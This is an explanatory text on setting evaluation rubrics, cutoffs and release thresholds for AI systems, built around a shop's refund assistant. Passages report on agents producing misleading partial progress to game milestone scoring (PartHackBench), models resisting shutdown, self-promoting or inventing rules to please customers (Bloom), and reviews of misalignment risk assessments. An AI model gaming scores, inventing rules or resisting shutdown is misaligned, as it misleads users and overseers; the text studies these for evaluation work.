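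The mixed rule suits the shop best. A vague explanation is a nuisance, but a customer who believes an invented rule may act on it.

If a case passes only when the assistant meets every criterion, adding criteria makes the test stricter. An assistant that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in 77% of attempts with five criteria and 70% with seven. Pass rates under this rule are therefore hard to compare between rubrics of different lengths.

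A weighted rule can make some criteria compulsory without anyone deciding that they should be. With yes-or-no scoring and a cutoff of 80%, an attempt can't pass if it misses a criterion worth more than 20% of the points. In the kettle case, that applies to the refund (40%) and the identity check (32%). If the shop lowered the cutoff to 65%, an attempt that skipped only the identity check would pass with 68%. Listing a skipped identity check as a critical failure is safer than relying on the cutoff. Setting a minimum on every yes-or-no criterion would require them all, so with such a rubric the mixed rule should apply its minimum only to the critical criteria.

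### What partial credit keeps

Anthropic advises teams to give partial credit on tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet both fail under pass-or-fail grading. Suppose an engineer improves the refund assistant so that its 24 failed attempts score 70% on average instead of 30%, though none reaches the cutoff. The pass rate stays at 88%, but the average score across all attempts rises by 4.8 points, so the engineer can see that the change helped.

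An average score can also hide whether the assistant ever finishes the job. An assistant that scores 84% on every case has the same average as one that scores 100% on 168 of the 200 cases and zero on the other 32. With a cutoff of 85%, the first passes no cases and the second passes 84% of them. The shop can use partial scores to improve the assistant and pass-or-fail verdicts to decide whether to release it.

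Partial credit is harder to judge consistently. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had model judges decide whether research reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 3,695 items using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match. The best judge scored 0.806 with three labels and 0.893 when "partially satisfied" counted as not satisfied. All three judges did better with two labels, although partly because fewer labels leave fewer ways to disagree.

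Partial credit can also reward progress that doesn't last. Suppose the assistant issues the $60 refund and then cancels it. A judge that awards points for each milestone reached would still give credit for the refund, although the customer ends up without the money. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, measured this effect with pairs of unfinished attempts at the same task, one honest and one misleading, that ended with the same goals achieved. They obtained such pairs for 15 of 18 test tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a milestone-based score gave the misleading attempts an average of 0.252 more credit than the honest ones.

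Two model judges were much harder to mislead on the same pairs, with average gains of 0.022 and 0.017. Pass-or-fail scoring gave no extra credit, but it scored every unfinished attempt as zero, which understated the honest attempts' progress by an average of 0.540. Scoring only the goals still met at the end, as the shop's refund criterion does, avoided both problems. A language model searched for the misleading attempts, so the results don't show how often agents produce them in ordinary use.

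### EverydayBench

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed rule to 77 tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. In one task, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studio flats. Many answers could be right, so the task has fixed conditions instead of an answer key. For example, the monthly cost must be correct and within the user's limit, and the listing must support the quoted rent. Each task has 7.6 conditions on average, and at least three people agreed on them.

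Code first checks matters such as arithmetic and file structure, and a model checks claims against the web pages that the agent cites. A model judge, GPT-5.4, then uses these findings to score each component of the result, such as a table or a recommendation, from 1 to 5. The rubric describes three of the levels:

- 1: the component is missing or mostly unsatisfactory.
- 3: the component partly does what the user needs.
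- 5: the component fully does what the user needs.

Scores of 2 and 4 fall between these descriptions. The total is a weighted average of the component scores, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A task passes if the total is at least 85% and every component scores at least 3. A result in the wrong format gets zero for every component.

To check the judge, two people scored 72 components from 16 tasks. The average kappa, calculated so that a near miss counts as partial agreement, was 0.628 between the judge and the people and 0.642 between the two people, so the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did. But even a one-point disagreement can decide whether a task passes, because if the task has four equally weighted components, one point on one of them changes the total by 5 percentage points.

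The researchers tested 23 combinations of models, agent software and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 tasks (54.55%). Across all combinations, 32.30% of attempts passed. Many results from the leading combinations fell just short. Among four high-scoring combinations, 57% of components scored below 5, but 72% of those scored 4.

A verdict can also go out of date. When the researchers judged a saved set of results again 30 days later against the live web pages, the average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% because the pages no longer supported some of the claims.

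### Why a cutoff affects pass rates more than rankings

Huang and colleagues also recalculated the pass rates of 19 combinations with different cutoffs, keeping the minimum component score at 3. The last column compares each ranking with the one at 85%, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Cutoff | All 19 combinations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, high effort | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
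| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 38.96% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 28.57% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 22.08% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 9.09% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 1.30% | 0.868 |

Raising the cutoff lowers every agent's pass count but usually changes the ranking little, because an agent with generally higher scores usually stays ahead. The order can change when two agents' scores have different spreads. With the agent software Codex, GPT-6 Luna passed 48 tasks at the 75% cutoff and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 42, but at 85% GPT-5.6 Luna led 25 to 23. At 95%, so few tasks pass that one or two can change an agent's rank. Opus 5.5 passed nine tasks at that cutoff, and two combinations of model and agent software passed none.

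An absolute pass rate depends heavily on the cutoff for passing a case. The same 77 results from Opus 5.5 give a pass rate of 86% or 12%, depending on the cutoff. Anyone who publishes a pass rate should therefore state the cutoff and, ideally, show the distribution of scores.

The minimum component score made much less difference. Removing it let only five more of the 1,463 attempts pass, and raising it to 4 lowered the pass rate from 31.72% to 28.78%. The 85% cutoff already leaves little room for a weak component. With four equally weighted components, an attempt that scores 2 on one must score 5 on the other three to reach 85%. The minimum would probably matter more with a lower cutoff, but the researchers varied it only at 85%.

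A round cutoff such as 80%, or the 7 out of 10 used by Anthropic's automated evaluation tool Bloom, means little until someone looks at results near it. The shop could have its employee label attempts from the tuning cases as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the scores. It could then choose the cutoff that best separates the two groups, perhaps setting it higher if false passes do more harm than false fails. If the shop changes its judge, it should repeat this process, since the new judge may be stricter.

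### Scores close to the cutoff

Small variations in scoring change a verdict only when the score is near the cutoff. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a hiring test. Four models scored 572 CVs against job descriptions, seven times each, using a rubric with seven weighted criteria. A CV counted as a fit if it scored at least 50 out of 100. Two of the models, JEV and Laya, are *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

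| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score across runs | Labels that differed from the CV's most common label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% |

Suppose a CV averages 52 points and its scores follow a bell curve. With Luna's typical variation, it would fall below the cutoff of 50 in about 31% of runs, while a CV that averages 60 would do so in less than 1%. The share of changed labels therefore depends on both the model and how many CVs score near the cutoff.

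Ul Haq and colleagues confirmed this by recalculating the labels for every whole-number cutoff from 5 to 95. Labels changed most often when many CVs scored near the cutoff. At cutoffs below 22 and above 73, where few did, neither JEV nor GPT-6.1 Sol changed more than 1.0% of its labels. Stable labels can still be wrong. Laya gave identical scores every time, but on another set of CVs it distinguished suitable from unsuitable candidates little better than chance.

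The shop should count how many of its 200 attempts score near the cutoff. If 10 of the 176 passes scored between 80% and 85%, raising the cutoff from 80% to 85% would reduce the pass rate to 83%, below the overall threshold. The shop could have the judge rescore borderline attempts several times and use the average. With Luna's variation, averaging five scores would reduce the chance of failing the 52-point CV from 31% to 14%. The shop should rescore attempts on both sides of the cutoff, because rechecking only failures would bias the results.

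The rule must also specify whether a score exactly at the cutoff passes. In METR's misconfigured tasks, the instructions called for at least a certain score, but the grading required more than that score.

Scores often equal the cutoff exactly when criteria are yes-or-no, because only a few totals are possible. With the shop's weights, a curt reply with a wrong explanation gets 20 of 25 points, or exactly 80%. With five equally weighted criteria, any cutoff from 61% to 80% requires meeting at least four, while a cutoff of 81% requires all five.

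### Several attempts at the same case

If the shop runs each case several times, it must also decide whether one success in k attempts is enough, as in pass@k, or whether all k must succeed, as in pass^k. With n attempts at a case and c successes, evaluators can estimate both measures from every possible group of k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts and k is 3. There are 10 possible groups of three attempts. None consists only of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate would instead give 0.8³, or about 0.51. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the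 cube more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it. The evaluator then averages the pass@3 and pass^3 estimates over all the cases.

The shop can't calculate pass^3 from its 88% pass rate, because the answer depends on how the failures are spread across cases:

| How the 88% comes about | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 88% of the time | 99.8% | 68% |
| 88% of cases always pass and 12% never do | 88% | 88% |

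Real systems usually fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent attempting software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^3 would be 37.5%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be only 12.5%.

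Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. It would make the refund assistant look better than it is, since a second attempt doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong person. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect consistent behaviour. But each customer's request gets only one attempt, so the expected share of wrong decisions is 12% in both rows of the table, whatever the pass^k. Comparing pass^k with the single-attempt rate shows whether the mistakes keep happening on the same cases.

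Princeton University's comment to NIST points out that developers can address failures that always affect the same identifiable tasks, but that failures that move from task to task are much harder to guard against. If the assistant always fails when a customer paid partly with a gift voucher, the shop can send those requests to its employee. If it fails at random on ordinary requests, the shop doesn't know which ones to send. The shop ran each case only once, so it can't yet tell which problem it has.

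### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 with known errors. They calculated *outcome consistency* for each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the formula had given zero to every task with mixed results, so it couldn't distinguish one failure in five from two. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

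Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists corrected average consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. One agent with 74.6% accuracy scored 0.83. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, its expected score over five runs would have been only about 0.4, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks. An agent can also score high by failing the same tasks repeatedly. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time and still scored 0.80.

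Newer models were more accurate, but their overall reliability improved much less. Overall reliability also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own success. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The study covers models released up to mid-2026, so the newest models may do better.

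Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, much as the shop does with its critical failures.

They also tested whether agents could handle the same instructions in different words. Across the 15 agents, average accuracy on the reworded tasks was 76% to 96% of accuracy on the originals. Repeating a case word for word therefore misses some of the variation that customers' different wording will cause. The shop should repeat several variants of each scenario and check whether the assistant gives the same decision when only the wording changes.

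## Setting the pass rate a system must reach

The shop set its overall threshold at 85% based on how many wrong decisions it could tolerate. It could instead have based the threshold on how well the previous assistant performed, how well its employee does the job, or what people who know refunds would consider good enough. These approaches can give very different numbers.

### The previous version or a person as the standard

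The easiest threshold to agree on is the score of the system already in use. If last year's assistant passed 84% of the cases, the new one has to pass at least 84% of the same cases with the same judge. This minimum is sensible only if the old version was good enough for the new job. The shop's old assistant drafted decisions for an employee to approve, so matching it doesn't justify removing the employee. A team that accepts any version scoring at most one point below the last can also lose five points over five releases without breaking its rule.

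The shop could also have its employee decide the 200 cases and require the assistant to do at least as well. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that this standard leaves several choices open. Some people perform better than others, so someone has to decide whether to compare the system with the average person or the best one. The right comparison also depends on the system's role. A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may be useful even if it performs less well than they do. One argument for demanding more of a machine than of a person is that its decisions are harder to contest. If the system does something nobody did before, there is no human score to match.

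Suppose three employees get 91%, 94% and 97% of the cases right. The average is 94%, and the best score probably includes some luck. Human scores also depend on the rubric, which may be why physicians scored poorly on HealthBench Professional.

The assistant and a team of three employees can also pose different risks when their scores are equal, because the employees have different blind spots while every copy of the assistant has the same ones. A fraudster who finds a story that works on the assistant can use it hundreds of times before anyone notices.

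### Standard setting in educational testing

Examiners use *standard setting* to decide what score shows that someone is fit to practise as a nurse or a pilot. The best-known method comes from a 1971 handbook chapter by William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service. In the *Angoff method*, experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent, whom Angoff called the "minimally acceptable person". They estimate the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark. Panels often discuss their first estimates, look at how real candidates did, and then estimate again.

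Three people who know the refund policy might give these estimates for five of the shop's cases:

| Case | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle arrived cracked, day 12 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| One of three items broken | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Honest claim on day 45 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Paid partly with a voucher | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Invented damage | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
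| **Pass mark** | **84.6%** | **89.0%** | **82.6%** | **85.4%** |

If the same pass marks held for all 200 cases, the assistant's 88% would meet those set by experts A and C but not the one set by B. With only three experts, the standard error of the average is about 1.9 points, so another panel could easily have set a different threshold.

The estimates are hard to make. In 1998, James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a science test. The teachers weren't very accurate about the whole group and were less accurate about the borderline pupils. In 1993, a National Academy of Education panel had reviewed the method's use in the US national school assessment and called the method "fundamentally flawed", although other testing specialists defended it.

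In the *contrasting groups* method, which Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky described in their 1982 manual *Passing Scores*, experts judge people instead of questions. They sort candidates whose work they know into competent and not competent. The candidates then take the test, and the examiners choose the score that best separates the two groups. The shop could use its employee's labels to choose its case threshold in the same way.

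To apply this method to whole systems, the shop would need several versions of the assistant whose quality it already knew. Suppose the employee has supervised 12 versions for a month each and judged six acceptable. Those six scored 84%, 87%, 89%, 90%, 92% and 93% on the test, and the other six scored 71%, 76%, 79%, 82%, 85% and 86%. A threshold of 87% would reject one acceptable version and all six unacceptable ones. A threshold of 84% would pass all six acceptable versions and two unacceptable ones. The choice depends on whether it is worse to reject an acceptable version or to pass an unacceptable one. Most teams don't have 12 versions that have each done a month of supervised work, and the next model may fail in ways that none of the earlier ones did.

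### Whether an AI system can be "barely competent"

Experts can imagine a borderline nurse because they have worked with some. They also know that a candidate who can handle difficult cases can usually handle easy ones. AI systems are less predictable. The assistant might spot an elaborate fraud and then miscalculate a refund because the customer used a voucher. In Keller and colleagues' tests, question writers' difficulty labels only weakly matched the models' results, so experts would probably struggle to guess how a borderline model would do on each case.

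A pass mark borrowed from a human exam doesn't mean the same thing for a model. In 2023, Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the roughly 60% needed to pass the US medical licensing exam. A medical student's pass is one piece of evidence alongside years of supervised clinical training, which a model with the same score hasn't had.

The Angoff method is more useful if the experts instead estimate how often the shop could accept a failure on each kind of case, because they no longer have to imagine a borderline machine. But the 70% for invented damage then means the shop would tolerate being cheated by three in ten fraudsters. Setting that figure is a business decision, and the people who know the refund policy best may not be the right ones to make it.

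### What a wrong decision costs

The shop's 85% comes from its costs. When the assistant decides a request correctly without review, the shop saves $6 of the employee's time. When it decides wrongly, the shop saves the same $6 but loses an average of $40, for a net cost of $34. If p is the share of correct decisions, the average gain per request is

6p − 34(1 − p) = 40p − 34

This is positive only when p is above 34/40, or 85%. In general,

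break-even rate = net cost of a wrong decision / (net cost of a wrong decision + saving from a correct one)

Each percentage point of pass rate is worth 40 cents per request. At 88%, the shop gains $1.20 per request by dropping the review. After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated pass rate is 83%, and at that rate the shop loses 80 cents per request.

The calculation assumes that the employee catches every mistake. If 3% of decisions are still wrong after review, review costs $6 plus 3% of $40, or $7.20 per request, and the break-even rate falls to 82%. The shop should measure its employee's accuracy before it sets a threshold.

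The break-even rate also depends on which mistakes the assistant makes. The $40 is an average over the 24 failures in the test set, and the average changes with the mix of requests:

| Type of request | Cost of a wrong decision | Wrong per 100, test set | Wrong per 100, last month's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward valid claim | $20 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Valid claim for part of an order | $20 | 2 | 1.5 |
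| Honest claim not covered | $40 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dishonest claim | $56 | 5 | 1.25 |
| **Total cost per 100 requests** | | **$480** | **$230** |

On last month's mix, a wrong decision costs about $30 on average, and the break-even rate is about 80%. The shop could more simply compare the total cost of mistakes with the $600 it saves on every 100 requests. These figures rely on the judge's verdicts, so the real costs are probably higher.

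Someone still has to decide whose losses count. The $20 for a wrongly refused claim covers the shop's support call and lost goodwill, but not the $60 that the customer should have received. Adding that $60 to each straightforward claim raises the test set total to $600, which eliminates the gain. Putting a price on errors is even harder in medicine. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that multiplying one type of error by a fixed factor relies on the ethically controversial assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system.

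### A separate limit for rare, severe errors

The cost rule can fail badly when a mistake is rare and very expensive. Suppose that in one request out of 1,000 the assistant sends a customer's payment details to a stranger, at a cost of $20,000. That adds $20 to the average cost of a request, far more than the $6 the shop saves. Yet a test of 200 independent cases has an 82% chance of containing no such leak, so the assistant could still get an excellent pass rate.

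When an evaluator sees no failures in n independent attempts, the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. So 200 attempts without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 1.5%, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The shop should set a separate limit for leaks of customers' records. Because it can't easily test for errors this rare, it should also make them harder to commit, for example by blocking the assistant's access to other customers' records.

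When a test measures a dangerous ability, even a low success rate can be a concern. According to Irregular, whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts unnoticed, each with a 5% chance of success, will succeed at least once 64% of the time. The 5% rate matters much less if the first failure sets off an alarm.

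### Requiring the estimate or the lower end to clear the threshold

The assistant's 88% clears the 85% threshold, but its confidence interval starts at 83.5%. Whether it passes depends on which number the shop compares with the threshold. If the estimate has to reach 85%, the assistant needs 170 passes. If the lower end of the interval has to, it needs 179. The two rules lead to different mistakes, as the chances of passing show:

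| True pass rate | Estimate must reach 85% | Lower end must reach 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | less than 0.1% |
| 83% | 26% | 1% |
| 85% | 55% | 4% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 92% | more than 99.9% | 92% |

(The chances assume independent cases and an accurate judge.)

Under the first rule, an assistant whose true pass rate is 83% passes about a quarter of the time. Under the second rule, it almost never passes, but the shop rejects an assistant whose true rate is 90% about a third of the time. Testing on more cases reduces both risks. With a little over 400 independent cases, the 90% assistant would have a 90% chance of passing under the second rule.

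A shop that cared only about average profit would use the estimate itself. Profit rises linearly with the share of correct decisions, so if the estimate is equally likely to be two points too high or too low, the possible gain and loss cancel out. The stricter rule makes sense when a bad release is hard to undo or other people bear the losses.

The choice of rule affects the refund assistant's result only if the shop doesn't correct for the judge's errors. The uncorrected pass rate of 88% meets the first rule but not the second. The corrected rate of 83% fails both, although its interval includes rates above 85%.

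The shop could also choose a partial release, dropping the review only for a group of requests on which the assistant does especially well. Straightforward valid claims look promising, with a pass rate of 95%, but the shop may not be able to tell a dishonest claim from a valid one until someone investigates. It would need to choose a group it can identify in advance, such as requests for small refunds from long-standing customers, and test the assistant on that group.

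### Fixing the threshold in advance

All these calculations involve judgement, so it is easy to justify whatever threshold the result happens to clear. Suppose the shop learns that the corrected pass rate is 83%, and only then checks the employee's work and finds the 3% error rate. The threshold falls to 82% and the assistant passes. The finding may be accurate, but the shop looked for it because the result was disappointing. If it had looked just as hard for reasons to raise the threshold, it might have found some, such as successful fraudsters trying again.

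Gekker and colleagues prefer to set thresholds for what a system can do rather than for the overall level of risk. This is partly to avoid disputes once the results are in, since experts can check capability thresholds against test results, and risk thresholds leave more to argue about.

Some later changes to the threshold are legitimate. If fraud losses double, or the shop decides to let the assistant approve larger refunds, the old threshold no longer fits the decision. A new judge may require a new threshold if the old threshold was chosen by comparing the old judge's scores. A useful test is whether the shop would have made the same change if the result had been the opposite. The shop should also publish the result under both thresholds and, if the change reverses the decision, confirm it on new cases.

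### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define an appropriate level. High-risk systems include those used in education and law enforcement, as well as many medical devices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system does the job it was designed for, not just its share of correct answers. Providers must list the measures they used, justify them, and report expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they may assess their own compliance.

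European standards bodies are writing a standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the hardest choices to providers and, eventually, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They argue that one threshold couldn't work for uses as different as those the Act covers.

What counts as "appropriate" in melanoma detection depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to refer a healthy patient. If missing one is 50 times as bad, then under the cost rule, the program should refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 200 times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.5%. A program with the lower cutoff would refer many more healthy people and miss fewer cancers. Test data can show how many errors of each kind a program makes, but not whether a missed melanoma should count as 50 or 200 times as bad.

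Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that fines, which can reach €15 million, start in August 2027, but providers should check the text in force before relying on that date.

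### Capability thresholds at AI developers

Developers of the most powerful models tie some thresholds to specific catastrophic harms. A high score is undesirable here, because a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective July 8) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

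The policy doesn't translate these descriptions into test scores. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, ideally to outside bodies with the power to reject the argument. This avoids tying the policy to a test that may soon be too easy. But Anthropic concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and Gekker and colleagues want thresholds on which experts can agree. Anthropic also doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if it would be the only developer doing so.

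Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research comes closest to a number. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress takes one, but only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. For example, if computing power and efficiency normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would give an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares the current speed with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research.

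METR investigated this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to Anthropic's non-public data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's baseline may not match the one in Anthropic's policy, but the estimate is close to the threshold and the interval extends well above and below it.

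The rule that was cautious for the refund assistant would be reckless here, because if Anthropic waited until the lower end of the interval reached 2, it would delay stronger protections until it was nearly certain that progress had doubled. A cautious developer would act as soon as the upper end reached 2, and it is already at 3.

Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself mean that disaster is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves the level "Critical" for abilities that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. Mowshowitz's *AI #181* (August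 2026) reported that OpenAI had classified its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and that a wide release was still on track.

Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons have changed since the previous report. There can be good reasons for this. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated and could no longer show how close a model was to the threshold. Outsiders can judge a revision properly only if the developer also says where its models stand under the old wording.

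### When the conclusion is accepted but the evidence is inadequate

The same risk report considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. It rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

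It matters whether a method can detect high risk, because one that can't will report low risk either way. Suppose an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 90% sure the risk was low should be only about 91% sure after a "low" result. A pass is similarly weak evidence when it comes from a model judge that passes nearly everything.

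Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

METR had reached a similar verdict earlier in the year about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

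Outside review can supply evidence that a developer's own report lacks, but readers may not be able to check that evidence. In the assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR freely published its main conclusions and a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

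## Why the choices are usually made separately, and what automated tools do

The shop has chosen its cases, rubric, judge and thresholds separately. It could instead describe what it wants to test and let an automated tool make most of these choices. Three recent tools, Bloom, One-Eval and BenchMeUp, each automate a different part of the work, but none sets the score required for release.

### Bloom

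Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 to measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting a shutdown. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it works. A researcher writes a configuration file that describes the behaviour and may include example conversations. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. A model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour and why it matters.
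2. A model writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, including who the user is and what instructions the tested model receives.
3. A model plays the user, and any tools, in a conversation with the tested model.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. For example, the shop could describe the behaviour "invents a refund rule to please a customer" and have Bloom hold 100 conversations with the assistant. If 12 scored 7 or more, the rate would be 12%. Bloom's developers needed only a few days to design and generate tests for four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models.

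The developers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. The developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which probably raised those models' correlations. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show how well the judge handles any one of them. A rank correlation also can't show whether a judge is too lenient, although Opus 4.1 agreed well with people on which transcripts belonged at the top and bottom of the scale.

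The developers also tested whether Bloom could detect known differences. They created ten altered models, each with hidden instructions to show one odd behaviour, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects, and compared each with its unaltered version. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, where the developers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model already promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but it doesn't show that a rate of 12% is accurate, because nobody knows the true rate.

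The rate also depends on which models Bloom uses. When the developers asked for scenarios to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote many that leaned towards the Democrats. In another experiment, they kept 50 scenarios fixed and changed only the model that played the user. One of the altered models was supposed to grow more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was only about 1 point higher than the unaltered model's when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points higher when the other three models did.

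In its announcement of Bloom, Anthropic says that such settings change the absolute results but leave the ranking of models largely the same. The detailed results only partly support this. In a study of how much four Claude models favour themselves, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.38 when the developers varied the amount of reasoning and 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations.

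People still do much of the work. They define the behaviour, read sample conversations, and adjust the settings until the test measures what they intended. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on phase. People also choose the cutoff of 7. Bloom's developers advise against using it to check objective correctness, so it suits the shop's question about invented rules better than the one about refund amounts. Bloom also simulates the tools, so there would be no real order database in which to check whether the money had moved.

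### One-Eval and BenchMeUp

One-Eval finds existing benchmarks instead of writing new cases. A user describes what to test in ordinary language, and the tool selects benchmarks, downloads them and works out how to run and score them. In *One-Eval*, Shen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on 100 requests without correcting it. It found at least one candidate benchmark for 99 requests, configured the data correctly for 85 of those, and also recommended metrics for 84 of the 85. The median request took about 11 minutes.

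The trial stopped just before One-Eval would have run a model, and it didn't measure whether the benchmarks suited the requests. In a separate example, a user wanted to test general knowledge and "some light reasoning", and One-Eval's suggestions included MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A plan like this could count as a success in the trial even if the user would have rejected it. In normal use, One-Eval pauses so the user can approve or change the plan, because a poorly chosen benchmark can make the results meaningless.

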